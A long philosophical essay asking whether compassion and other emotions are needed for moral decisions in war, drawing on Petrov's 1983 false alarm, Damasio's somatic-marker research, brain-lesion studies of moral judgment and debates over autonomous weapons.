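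George Orwell described his own act of mercy during the Spanish Civil War. He had gone out to shoot at the enemy trenches when a man jumped out and ran along the top in full view, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire. He admitted he was a poor shot and was thinking mainly about getting back to his own trench, but he said he also held back partly because of the trousers, which made the man visibly a fellow creature rather than one of the "Fascists" he had come to shoot at.

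The philosopher Michael Walzer collected this and similar cases from soldiers' memoirs, in which men found it hard to fire at an enemy who was taking a bath or smoking a cigarette. Cutright (2021), a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, cites them in *Empathy and Jus in bello* as evidence that soldiers cannot shut out empathy for long. Cutright uses "empathy" to mean understanding what another person's experience is like from the inside, which need not include caring about that person.

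The laws of war permitted Orwell to shoot, so his feeling led him to make an exception that no rule required. Whether the exception was good is less clear. The other enemy soldiers were just as human as the man holding up his trousers, and that man may have shot at Orwell's comrades the next day. Perhaps the trousers were an irrelevant detail that happened to move Orwell. Or perhaps they helped him see something that was true of every man in the opposite trench, in which case he saw it in only one of them and was still ready to shoot the others.

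Compassion can also come too late. Cutright describes a 2003 raid in Iraq on the home of a former Iraqi colonel who was organising insurgents. A man rushed into the entry room, bent over with his hands hidden, and two of the four soldiers shot him. About thirty seconds later, once the house was secure, they began giving him first aid, but he died in front of his wife and young daughter. He was the colonel, and his hands were empty. One of the soldiers who shot him also had a wife and a young daughter, and could not stop wondering whether the man had been protecting his family or had tripped.

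Cutright thinks that training had interrupted this soldier's empathy during the raid and that it returned once the danger had passed. If so, he had already shot the man when empathy made him consider what the man might have been doing. Empathy may have made him more willing to give first aid, but the laws of war require soldiers to care for wounded enemies anyway. Cutright accepts that soldiers should suspend empathy while killing justifiably, and compares them to a surgeon who does better not to imagine the patient's experience while cutting. The comparison works less well at a checkpoint, where a guard may decide whether to fire only a second before firing. If he has suspended his empathy so that he can shoot, he has probably also suspended it while deciding whether to shoot.

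Human soldiers can refuse to take part in an atrocity, and sometimes they are obliged to. Johnson and Axinn (2013) found it hard to imagine how a machine given a wrongful order could override its own software. Other critics add that horror might keep a soldier from obeying an order to kill civilians, but an autonomous weapon hacked to kill them would have nothing in it to stop the attack.

A machine can be programmed to refuse an order, so refusing doesn't require it to override its software. A lift won't move while its doors are open, however often a passenger presses the button. Engineers could in principle build a weapon that won't fire at anyone it identifies as surrendering, whoever gives the order. It might fail to recognise a surrender, but that would be an error of perception, which soldiers also make.

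Hacking is a harder problem, since anyone who can rewrite a machine's goals can probably also rewrite its refusals, and could presumably delete its compassion if it had any. Soldiers are safer in this respect largely because their minds are hard to change. An officer planning a massacre has to win over his men through propaganda, habit or fear, and any one of them may refuse or report him. A hacker might alter a thousand identical weapons in an afternoon. Engineers could make this somewhat harder by building the refusals into hardware that nobody can change remotely, or by requiring several people to approve any change. These protections could fail, but giving the machine feelings would not strengthen them.

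The same emotion can prompt both good and bad exceptions to a rule. A guard who pities a weeping driver may let a bomb through. Cutright warns that people empathise more easily with members of their own group, and that in war, empathy with comrades can overwhelm empathy with enemies and civilians. Empathy with the victims of an attack can also turn into a desire for revenge, which can lead to the anger and abuse that advocates of robot soldiers hope to avoid. Cutright's remedy is to empathise with the attackers too. But a soldier who has just lost a friend is unlikely to feel like doing that, so he will have to rely on something else, such as a principle or a habit of fairness, to recognise that he should.

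### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile. It soon reported four more. The protocol required Petrov to tell his superiors that an attack was under way, but he told them that the system had malfunctioned. He was right. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches. People who write about autonomous weapons cite the case as a warning about machines that can't detect when their rules don't fit. Petrov's own accounts give only limited support for reading it as a case of humane feeling overcoming a rule.

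Fear seems mostly to have got in Petrov's way. He told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that he had only to pick up the phone but couldn't move, and that he felt as if he were sitting on a hot frying pan. In a 2004 interview carried by the Sun Journal, he said he was in a stupor and his legs felt weak until his "feeling of duty took over". That feeling may have got him moving, but it can hardly explain what he chose to report, since his official duty was to confirm the attack.

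His reasons for doubting the alarm were mostly about evidence:

- He had learned to expect an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense.
- The satellite system was fairly new, and according to WGBH (2017) he did not completely trust it.
- The alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checking, which he found suspiciously clean.
- Ground radar had not picked up any missiles. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because radar could detect missiles only well after their launch.

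A machine could use all of this information. The Soviet computer apparently classified what the satellite detected without considering how a country would likely start a nuclear war.

*Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) quotes Petrov telling The Washington Post in 1999, "I had a funny feeling in my gut." The explanation that follows is that people don't start a war with only five missiles. The feeling was probably how he experienced an inference that he could also put into words. It may have helped him reach the conclusion quickly, but it was a feeling about the evidence and had little to do with compassion for the people who would die.

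A film about Petrov shows him saying that he doesn't want to be responsible for starting a nuclear war. Petrov rejected this portrayal in an Associated Press interview, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). He said he had no time to think about whether he would start World War III, and "had to decide how reliable the information sent by the computer was".

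He also put the odds at 50-50, which is a problem for this account. If an attack and a malfunction seemed equally likely, he could not have decided which to report from the evidence alone. He would have needed some view of which mistake was worse. Wrongly reporting an attack might have led to a nuclear war, while wrongly reporting a malfunction would have used up some of the roughly twelve minutes Soviet leaders had to respond. Horror at the thought of causing a war may have swayed him without his being aware of it. It is just as possible that he made a quick judgment about the consequences and later forgot it, or that "50-50" was a loose way of saying he wasn't sure. Interviews given decades later can't establish which explanation is right.

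Petrov thought that his civilian education had made the difference. He believed that his colleagues would have reported an attack because they were professional soldiers, taught to give and obey orders. They were presumably as capable of fear and compassion as he was. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, doubts that the decision mattered as much as people say, because he thinks Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating.

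### The compassion argument in public debate

Campaigners against autonomous weapons still use the compassion argument, though often alongside arguments that don't depend on it. In November 2026, states met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which they have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and the conference agreed only to two more years of talks.

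Shortly before the meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued jointly with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots campaign, warned of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and a loss of accountability. Someone could accept all these concerns and still think emotion does more harm than good in war.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) appeals to compassion more directly. In a passage quoted by the news site Common Dreams, it repeats the organisation's 2012 objection that autonomous weapons "do not possess emotions like compassion that can generate restraint to violence". It also makes a separate objection, that the weapons would violate human dignity even if they made no errors. If compassion matters because it restrains violence, the first objection is much weaker against a machine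 that kills fewer civilians than soldiers do. The dignity objection does not depend on whether compassion restrains soldiers, if being killed by a machine is an indignity however careful the machine is.

Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* reports that, at the time of the conference, António Guterres called autonomous weapons "merciless" and Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said that machines cannot understand the value of human life. According to Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, the Holy See's position paper holds that moral judgment involves conscience and recognising others as people. RIIAL's *Santa Sede* reports that the paper also describes prudent judgment as a uniquely human virtue, which is close to the argument from practical wisdom. "Recognising others as people" could mean identifying them correctly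 or being moved by them, and a machine might be able to do the first without the second.

In a working paper of 4 November, described in Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*, the United States argued that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can reduce the risk to civilians. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, disputed claims of this kind. Deutschlandfunk's *Rotes Kreuz* (2026) reports her as saying that wars fought with the latest technology have led to indiscriminate destruction. That is a reason to distrust promises of cleaner wars, but humans made many of the decisions in those wars, so the destruction doesn't show what taking emotion out of the decisions would do.

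*AI, war and (in)humanity* (Wilson, 2025), a post on the Red Cross committee's law blog, defends emotion more fully. It argues that emotions prompt instinctive responses such as empathy and caution, which check violence and help soldiers perceive nuance. Wilson, a lecturer in law, also draws on the philosopher Jeff McMahan's view that combatants should always feel deep inhibitions about attacking noncombatants, and doubts that an algorithm could ever replicate these inhibitions. An algorithm may well be unable to replicate the feeling, but an inhibition protects civilians by stopping the soldier from shooting, and a constraint could stop a machine in the same way.

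Wilson concedes that emotions can also lead to revenge killings and calculated cruelty. She replies that AI is arguably no more predictable than people, because its workings are often opaque even to its makers. That is a good reason to be cautious about handing decisions to machines, but it doesn't show that soldiers' emotions prevent more civilian deaths than they cause. She gives no estimate of either number.

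## Weighing the options and choosing

After noticing what matters, the guard still has to choose between firing and waiting. The neurologist Antonio Damasio believes that people need emotion for this too. He had patients who could describe their options well but chose badly or couldn't choose at all. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he describes a patient with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex who drove to the laboratory one icy morning. The driver ahead of him skidded, braked in panic and slid into a ditch, but the patient drove calmly over the same ice. The next day, Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit, and he spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each. When Damasio told him to come on the second date, he said that was fine.

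The man drove well on ice because he already knew what to do, and panic would only have got in his way. He struggled to choose between two appointment dates because neither was better and he felt no urge to stop comparing them.

### Somatic markers

Damasio calls his explanation the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). It describes a process with four steps:

1. Someone makes a choice that turns out badly. For example, a man lends money to a charming acquaintance, never sees it again, and feels sick about it.
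2. His brain stores a link between that sort of choice and the sick feeling.
3. A year later, another charming acquaintance asks him for a loan, and his stomach tightens before he has thought about it.
4. The feeling marks lending as a bad option. He rejects it, or at least hesitates, and considers what else he could do.

Choices that turn out well leave positive markers in the same way. In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) repeat Damasio's comparison of a negative marker to an "alarm bell" and a positive one to a "beacon of incentive", and say that markers can also work without the person noticing them. According to the research survey *Unconscious knowledge*, the brain usually skips the bodily change and goes straight to the response the change would have caused. Damasio calls this shortcut an "as-if" loop.

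If a marker can be unfelt and can bypass the body, it is just a stored record of how a type of choice has worked out, used when a similar choice comes up. A chess program that has lost many games after bringing its queen out early can store such a record as a low score for that move. The human version may well depend on emotion, but the fourth step, in which the record guides the choice, doesn't seem to require feeling.

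### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa developed a card game to study these patients' decisions. The player gets $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards, and tries to win as much as possible. Every card from two of the decks pays $100, and every card from the other two pays $50, but some cards also carry a loss. Ten cards from a $100 deck bring in $1,000 and cost $1,250, so the player loses $250 overall. Ten cards from a $50 deck bring in $500 and cost $250, so the player gains $250 overall. The game ends after 100 cards, though the players don't know that.

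In 1997 the group ran the game with sensors that measured tiny changes in how much the players' skin sweated. They stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every 10 cards, to ask the players what they thought was going on. Healthy players began to sweat slightly more in the seconds before they reached for a risky deck. They also began to prefer the $50 decks, apparently before they could say which decks were good. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex never developed this anticipatory sweating. They kept choosing the $100 decks, and several did so even after working out that those decks were bad.

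The claim that healthy players chose well before they knew why has not held up. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the original study's vague questions had missed much of what the players knew. They asked 20 students those questions and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck, estimate its payouts and losses, and name the deck they would pick if they had to stick with one. Every time the researchers asked, most of these students could identify a deck that had worked out well for them so far. The students who were playing well nearly always knew enough to justify their choices, and students reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it.

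Maia and McClelland did not measure sweating, so they could not rule out that markers also influenced players' choices. Later researchers who combined detailed questions with skin sensors found no difference in anticipatory sweating between good and bad decks before players knew which were which. The sweating may also have been a response to risk. In the original game, the bad decks had the most variable payouts. When Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks varied most, players sweated more before choosing the good decks, and still chose them more often.

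Another possible explanation for the patients' poor play is that they learned to like the $100 decks and then had trouble changing their habits. Those decks look excellent at the start, and one of them doesn't produce a loss until about the ninth card, when the player loses $1,250 at once. The neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at first. Patients with the same kind of damage then played about as well as healthy people.

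Bechara and colleagues reply that the hypothesis never required markers to come before knowledge. In their view, it concerns whether an emotional signal helps knowledge affect behaviour, and they point to the patients who knew which decks were bad. They also argue that giving up a habit requires a "stop" signal, which is itself a somatic marker. The first point is fair, but the second makes the hypothesis very hard to test, because any player who abandons a bad deck then counts as having had a marker. Maia and McClelland claim only to have undercut most of the evidence for the hypothesis, not to have disproved it.

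Healthy emotions don't guarantee good play either. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (2022) found that the prospect of immediate gains led players to make shortsighted choices. The game also measures only how well people look after their own play money, so someone with poor moral judgment could still do very well at it.

Some patients knew which decks were bad but still chose from them, which suggests that in humans, knowing which option is best and choosing it depend on partly separate processes that something has to connect. Emotion may do this in people. A machine that estimates what each deck will pay and always chooses the deck with the highest estimate has that connection built in.

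### Moral verdicts after brain damage

Studies of the same kind of patient bear more directly on morality. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six patients who had acquired the damage as adults. All had much less empathy, guilt and embarrassment than before, but generally normal intelligence. The researchers compared them with twelve people who had brain damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people. Everyone read 50 scenarios and said whether they would take the action proposed in each.

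The patients gave ordinary answers when the scenario was not about morality, or when the harm was indirect, as in turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. They did the same when the harm was direct but nearly everyone found the choice easy. For example, all six refused to abandon a baby just to avoid caring for it. Their answers differed from other people's on 13 hard cases, such as smothering one's own baby to save a number of people. The odds that a patient would say yes to these were 4.70 times the odds for healthy people (p = .05) and 5.38 times the odds for people with damage elsewhere in the brain (p = .02). If healthy people said yes 30 per cent of the time, an odds ratio of 4.70 would mean that patients would say yes about 67 per cent of the time.

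There were only six patients, but they were more willing than both comparison groups in all 13 cases. Ciaramelli and colleagues reported a similar result from other patients that same year. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a later review of brain-injury research, describes the same pattern, in which patients mostly judge normally except when they have to imagine seriously injuring someone themselves. In those cases they also answer faster than other people.

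Consistent with these findings, healthy people who sweated more while considering such a dilemma were less likely to endorse the harm, according to research described in *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*. Damage to a different region, the hippocampus (best known for its role in memory), can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with this damage were less willing than healthy people to sacrifice one person for several and had stronger skin responses. Emotion therefore seems to influence what people choose in these dilemmas.

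Whether the brain damage improves the patients' answers depends on which answers are right, and the experiment can't settle that. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that does the most good overall, may prefer the patients' answers. Caltech's press office announced the 2007 study under the title *Certain Types of Brain Damage Can Improve Utilitarian Moral Judgments, Research Shows*. Someone who thinks it is wrong to smother a baby whatever the benefits will say that the patients have lost something that kept them from a terrible mistake.

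Attempted murder is a clearer case. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, gave nine patients short stories in which someone did or didn't mean to cause harm, and did or didn't cause it. In one version, a woman puts sugar in a friend's coffee, believing it is poison. In another, she puts in poison, believing it is sugar. Participants rated each act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible). All nine patients rated the failed attempts as more permissible than the accidents. The comparison groups rated the accidents as more permissible, though not significantly so. The patients gave normal ratings to accidents, successful attempts, and cases where harm was neither intended nor caused.

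Few moral theories would support these patients' ratings. The patients still rated a failed poisoning as worse than an innocent act with the same result, so they had not simply failed to understand what the woman was trying to do. Young and colleagues suggest that a bad intention normally produces an aversive emotion, and that without this emotion the patients gave too much weight to the outcome. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because the researchers didn't measure emotion during the task. Five of the nine patients had also taken part in the 2007 study, so the two results are not independent.

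Even if the explanation is correct, it only explains how humans give weight to intentions. A machine that can tell that a driver meant to set off a bomb, and that the detonator failed, could treat the intention as very serious without feeling anything about it, as long as its designers made sure it gave intentions that weight.

These patients still had emotions. In another experiment, they were more likely than other people to reject an unfair share of a sum of money, even though refusing meant getting nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (2008) argues that a simple difference in emotional responsiveness can't explain both results. Koenigs and colleagues answer that the damage weakens concern for others but leaves people prone to anger when provoked. If they are right, the patients are a poor model of a machine that feels neither concern nor anger.

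### Injuries in early childhood

Doctors have also followed a few people who suffered this damage as babies. A vehicle ran over one girl when she was fifteen months old, and she seemed to recover within days. By age three, she hardly reacted when her parents scolded or punished her. As a teenager she stole, lied constantly and attacked people, and she never showed guilt. A boy who had a brain tumour removed at three months also grew up to lie, steal and threaten people. Both had stable homes and well-behaved siblings. As adults they had normal basic mental abilities, but they reasoned about moral dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, as a child of about ten might. Patients injured as adults can usually reason about such dilemmas quite well.

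A later study, *Arrested development* (Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues, 2014), found a similar difference. People injured while growing up were more willing than others to approve of breaking a moral rule for their own benefit, while people injured as adults rejected such acts as firmly as healthy people did.

These cases fit the claim that humans need emotion to learn morality, perhaps because, as Blair proposed, a healthy child finds other people's distress unpleasant. The evidence is limited because such injuries are very rare, and the girl and the boy were not injured in exactly the same places. Their bodies still reacted normally to a sudden loud noise, so they had not lost all emotional response.

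The same evidence suggests that an emotionless learner would need a form of correction that doesn't depend on feeling. Punishment failed to change the girl's behaviour, but training can change a machine's behaviour whether or not the machine feels anything, because each correction directly alters the numbers that produce its next decision. The machine could still learn the wrong lesson, as the two patients did when they learned that the point of morality was to avoid punishment.

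### Greene's two processes

The psychologist Joshua Greene offered the best-known explanation of why people find sacrificial dilemmas hard. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people say they wouldn't push him, though most would flip a switch to send the trolley towards one person instead of five. In 2001, Greene and his colleagues scanned the brains of people considering such cases and found more activity in regions linked to emotion when the harm was direct.

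On Greene's dual-process account, a fast emotional reaction makes people reluctant to push the man, while slower, deliberate reasoning leads them to favour saving the larger number. Their judgment depends on which prevails. Brain damage that weakens the emotional reaction should therefore make people more willing to push, and Koenigs and colleagues found this in their patients.

Greene later changed his view of what the damaged region does. He and Amitai Shenhav proposed that it helps to combine different considerations into an overall verdict, as Hu and Jiang (2014) describe in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*. If that theory is correct, the patients may have some emotional reaction to the man on the bridge but fail to give it its usual weight. The 2007 result would then be less direct evidence about emotion than it first appeared.

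The main criticism of the dual-process account is that people may choose to save the larger number because they care little about the man on the bridge, as psychopaths perhaps do, and not because they have reasoned carefully. The philosopher Guy Kahane and his colleagues (2015) found that willingness to sacrifice one person for several was associated with selfish attitudes and did not indicate a general concern for humanity. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* offers a similar explanation for people with alexithymia, and suggests that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also find it less upsetting to imagine harming someone.

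More recent research on patients supports this criticism. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024), 25 patients with this damage chose between resting and making a physical effort to earn a reward, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for another person. When the reward was for someone else, they earned less and exerted less force than healthy people or patients with other injuries. If such patients would push a man off a bridge because they care about the five strangers it would save, they should also be willing to make a small effort for one stranger. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia* (2025) found that dementia patients who were less averse to harming others tended to have a thinner cortex in the same part of the brain.

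However, the region does not simply make people kinder. In the 2024 experiment, damage towards its outer side made patients more helpful than people with injuries elsewhere. Patients who seem to lack empathy may be unable to empathise, or may have little motivation to try. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, point out that earlier work left both possibilities open.

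An emotionless machine that chose to save the five could likewise have very different reasons for doing so. It might count every life equally, or it might have been built to protect the five and give no weight to the man on the bridge. The difference is clearer in how it treats the numbers in a simple case.

### The checkpoint in numbers

Some invented figures show how the decision works in the earlier example of the guard who sees a car approaching at dusk. The evidence puts the chance of an attack at 0.1. If it is an attack and the guard holds fire, four guards will die. If the car is innocent and the guard fires, three civilians will die. Firing always stops an attack, and the attackers' own deaths don't count.

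Firing leads to 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 expected deaths, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the people in the car are innocent. Holding fire leads to 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 expected deaths. If every life counts the same, the guard should clearly hold fire.

Now suppose a civilian's death counts *w* times as much as a guard's. If *p* is the chance of an attack, firing is better when 3*w*(1 − *p*) is less than 4*p*, or when *w* is less than 4*p* / [3(1 − *p*)]. If *p* is 0.1, *w* has to be below about 0.15. A guard who understood the odds and still fired would be treating one guard's life as worth more than six civilians' lives.

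| Estimated chance of attack | Expected deaths if the guard fires | Expected deaths if the guard holds fire | Firing is better if *w* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.33 |

Suppose instead that the guard values everyone equally but is so frightened that he puts the chance of an attack at 0.5. He expects 1.5 deaths if he fires now and 2.0 if he holds fire, so he fires. On the evidence he had, firing carries almost seven times as many expected deaths as holding fire.

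From the shots alone, an observer couldn't tell a guard who overestimates the danger from one who thinks civilians hardly matter. The first needs a better estimate, and the second needs better values. If engineers stored *p* and *w* separately in a machine, an inspector could read them and see which was wrong. But a machine that learned from thousands of past decisions might not contain either number in a form anyone could find.

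Compassion can make up for fear. Suppose the frightened guard also feels so much compassion for the people in the car that he counts a civilian's death as 1.5 times a guard's. By his estimate, firing would then lead to 2.25 weighted deaths and holding fire to 2.0, so he waits. He makes the right choice because his two mistakes happen to cancel out. On an evening when the chance of an attack really is 0.5, the same compassion will lead him to wait when firing would save more lives.

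Some people will object that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent a death. The calculation can allow for this with a higher *w*. If *w* is 5, firing is better only when the chance of an attack is above about 0.79. Others think that no number of lives saved can justify knowingly killing a child, and a machine could follow that as a fixed rule that no calculation can override. A real guard also has options the calculation leaves out, such as moving behind a barrier and waiting another second to see whether the car slows down.

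Once someone has set the weights, the guard doesn't need emotion to apply them. But the arithmetic doesn't show what *w* should be. Petrov would have had the same problem if he really thought the odds were 50-50. People probably learn how much a stranger's life matters partly through compassion and partly from others. A machine's value for *w* would come from its designers, its commanders, or the human decisions it learned from. The machine could therefore act on other people's feelings without having any of its own, but it could also act on their indifference.

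Someone also has to notice when the weights are wrong. If an army sets *w* at 0.1, its machines may fire at a car like this one every evening, and each shooting will be correct by the standard they were given. A villager whose brother was in one of those cars has good reason to complain. An officer who feels no pity for him could still ask whether the army would accept the same *w* if the cars came from its soldiers' home towns, and raise it if not. Perhaps a machine could be built to run the same check on its own weights, but it would need some reason to treat the result as important.

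## Acting for the right reasons, and remorse

Even if engineers built an emotionless guard that always reached the right verdict, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Jay Strawser think there would still be something wrong with letting it decide whom to kill. Such a guard would notice the child between the front seats, judge the danger correctly, give every life its proper weight, and never fire when it should wait. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they wanted objections that would hold however good the technology became. They argue that moral judgment can't be reduced to a list of rules, so a machine can't exercise it. They also argue that even a machine that never made a mistake would not be acting for the right reasons.

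### Whether moral judgment can be written down

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out the argument about rules roughly as follows:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if someone can write moral judgment down as a complete set of rules.
2. Nobody can do that.
3. Therefore, a machine can't exercise moral judgment.

Purves and his co-authors support the second step by citing philosophers such as John McDowell, who thought that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. A rule about keeping promises needs an exception for a man who is on his way to meet a friend for lunch and sees a child drowning. That exception needs its own exception if he is carrying insulin to someone who will die without it and a lifeguard is already in the water.

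Arandjelović, in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, replies that people's moral judgments are hard to codify because people are inconsistent, and that critics ask more of machines than of humans. Inconsistency probably explains some of the difficulty, but not in the drowning child case, where nearly everyone agrees and the list of exceptions keeps growing anyway.

The first step is easier to doubt. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a programmer can give a machine a large set of sample cases and let it work out its own principles. Purves and his co-authors rely here on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a computer working from explicit instructions could never reproduce people's intuitive know-how. A machine that learns from examples still follows instructions, but they are instructions for doing arithmetic and, like the chemistry of a neuron, are not a moral code.

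Even if the argument about rules succeeded, it wouldn't show that emotion is what machines lack. It leaves open what moral judgment requires beyond rules. The possibilities mentioned are consciousness, practical wisdom, and the ability to adjust one's principles and intuitions until they fit together. Only consciousness has much to do with feeling, and a conscious agent might still have no emotions.

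A machine may also be useful without full moral judgment. According to Arandjelović, the philosopher Susanne Burri suggests that a conscientious commander could limit its use to settings where it can recognise conditions that make killing permissible. This might work against warships in waters that no civilian vessel enters, but it doesn't help much at a checkpoint, where families and bombers arrive in the same kinds of car.

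Philosophical Disquisitions gives an example with invented numbers. A soldier with sound moral judgment chooses the wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and misreads what he sees. A machine that can't use moral reasons chooses wrongly 5 per cent of the time. Preferring the soldier means accepting 15 more wrong targets in every 100 choices, which would be justified only if acting for good reasons mattered a great deal.

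### The soldier who kills for bad reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser try to show that reasons for acting matter by describing soldiers who break no rules. One is a racist whose country is fighting a just war of self-defence. He enlists because most of the invaders belong to an ethnic group he hates, and he is delighted to be allowed to kill them. He shoots only legitimate targets, but most people would find something badly wrong with what he does, and would think worse of an army that recruited such men on purpose.

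The example shows that bad motives can taint a permissible killing. But the emotionless guard doesn't hate anyone, so it lacks the motive that makes the racist's conduct so repellent. Two of the three authors later accepted this point. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins write that the objection "cuts both ways", since a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. They add that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would be a reason to welcome the machines. Young (2022) goes further in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* He thinks it is better to deploy a weapon that can't have bad reasons than ordinary troops who will probably, but not certainly, have good ones. On his view, a concern for reasons favours human soldiers only if they are ideal.

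The other example is closer to a machine. A sociopath joins the army for ordinary selfish reasons. He doesn't enjoy hurting people, but the fact that an act would hurt someone never strikes him as a reason against it. According to Arandjelović, Burri replies that this man does no wrong only because his superiors happen never to give him a wrongful order. A machine that always judged correctly would not depend on such luck.

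That seems right, and the sociopath and the machine can also differ in what guides their choices. The sociopath holds fire because of his orders and his pay, and gives no weight to the lives of the family in the car. A machine that only executed commands would be like him. But if the goal of keeping civilians alive guides a machine's choices, the family's lives affect what it does, so even if it feels as little as he does, it isn't indifferent in the way he is.

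The objection from right reasons also has an awkward consequence, which its proponents accept. An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it, while a more advanced one might recognise a child and not explode. On their view, the advanced mine faces a serious objection that the ordinary one doesn't, because only the advanced mine chooses whom to kill and does so without the right reasons. They think the lives saved could outweigh this objection, and they say the same about autonomous weapons in general. So even if they are right, armies might be justified in using a machine that made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

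### What it takes to act for a reason

Skerker and colleagues say that acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, and that these probably require consciousness. The view that reasons consist of beliefs and desires is associated with the philosopher Donald Davidson. On this view, a woman's reason for taking an umbrella consists of her belief that it will rain and her desire to stay dry. If a belief and a settled aim are enough to act for a reason, emotion is not required. Other philosophers say that the agent must also regard something as counting in favour of the act, but that doesn't require emotion either.

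Whether a machine can have beliefs and aims is a separate dispute. Arandjelović thinks it obviously can, because he takes a reason to be any representation of knowledge that moves an agent to act, whether it is stored in neurons or in the numbers of an artificial network. This definition is too broad. A thermostat represents the temperature, and this causes it to turn on the heating, but hardly anyone would say that it has a reason to do so.

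A better test is what would change the machine's behaviour. Suppose one machine holds fire whenever a car has bedding on the roof, because the families' cars in its training examples usually did. It spares the right people for the wrong reason, and a bomber could exploit the mistake by tying a mattress to the roof. Another machine holds fire when it has evidence that the people inside are harmless, and changes its verdict when that evidence changes, whatever is on the roof. A machine that was right in every possible case would have to respond to evidence as the second one does, so perfect reliability is harder to separate from right reasons than it first seems. An agent could still be perfectly reliable without acting for the right reasons if it cared only about a reward that someone else gave it for being right.

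Skerker and colleagues have a deeper objection that does involve emotion. They think that to understand what another person's life is worth, one must first feel the importance of one's own. People learn this by choosing projects, being hurt when the projects fail, and coming to feel as well as know that they will die. A machine has no such experience, so they think it is less able to understand the worth of another's life than a sociopath, who at least values his own.

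This may well describe how people come to take other lives seriously, but as a claim about every agent it needs more support. Someone who has never wanted children can understand that losing a child is among the worst things that can happen to a parent, and can give up a great deal to prevent it. She can compare it with other losses, which a machine that had never valued anything could not do. But a machine with lasting aims could at least represent the people in the car as having aims that a bullet would end. Skerker and colleagues accept that an experienced soldier may kill without much emotion, and that a missile officer far from his targets can "intellectually grapple" with what he is doing. They say what matters is having the capacity for moral reasons, even in someone who isn't using it. If intellectual grappling is enough for the officer, it isn't clear why this must be a capacity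 for feeling.

### Helping from duty

Kant gave the best-known defence of acting well without feeling. In the *Groundwork*, he describes a kind man whose own grief has extinguished his sympathy for others. The man makes himself help them anyway, because it is his duty. Kant says that his help now has genuine moral worth for the first time.

Kant argued that sympathy leads to the right act only by luck. The philosopher Barbara Herman gives the example of someone who sees a stranger struggling late at night to carry something heavy out of the back door of an art museum, and helps out of sympathy. A person moved by duty would have wondered what the stranger was carrying. Kant later wrote that people should cultivate their sympathy by visiting places such as sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because sympathy helps them do what the thought of duty alone might not. An agent that never failed in its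 duty wouldn't need this help, although Kant would have denied that a machine without free will could act from duty.

Michael Stocker's 1976 example of a hospital visitor is the standard reply. You are recovering from a long illness, bored and restless, when Smith comes to see you again. You tell him he is kind to cross the whole city for a friend. He says he is only doing his duty, and you assume he is being modest. But as you talk, you realise that he came out of duty and not because he likes you, and you are disappointed.

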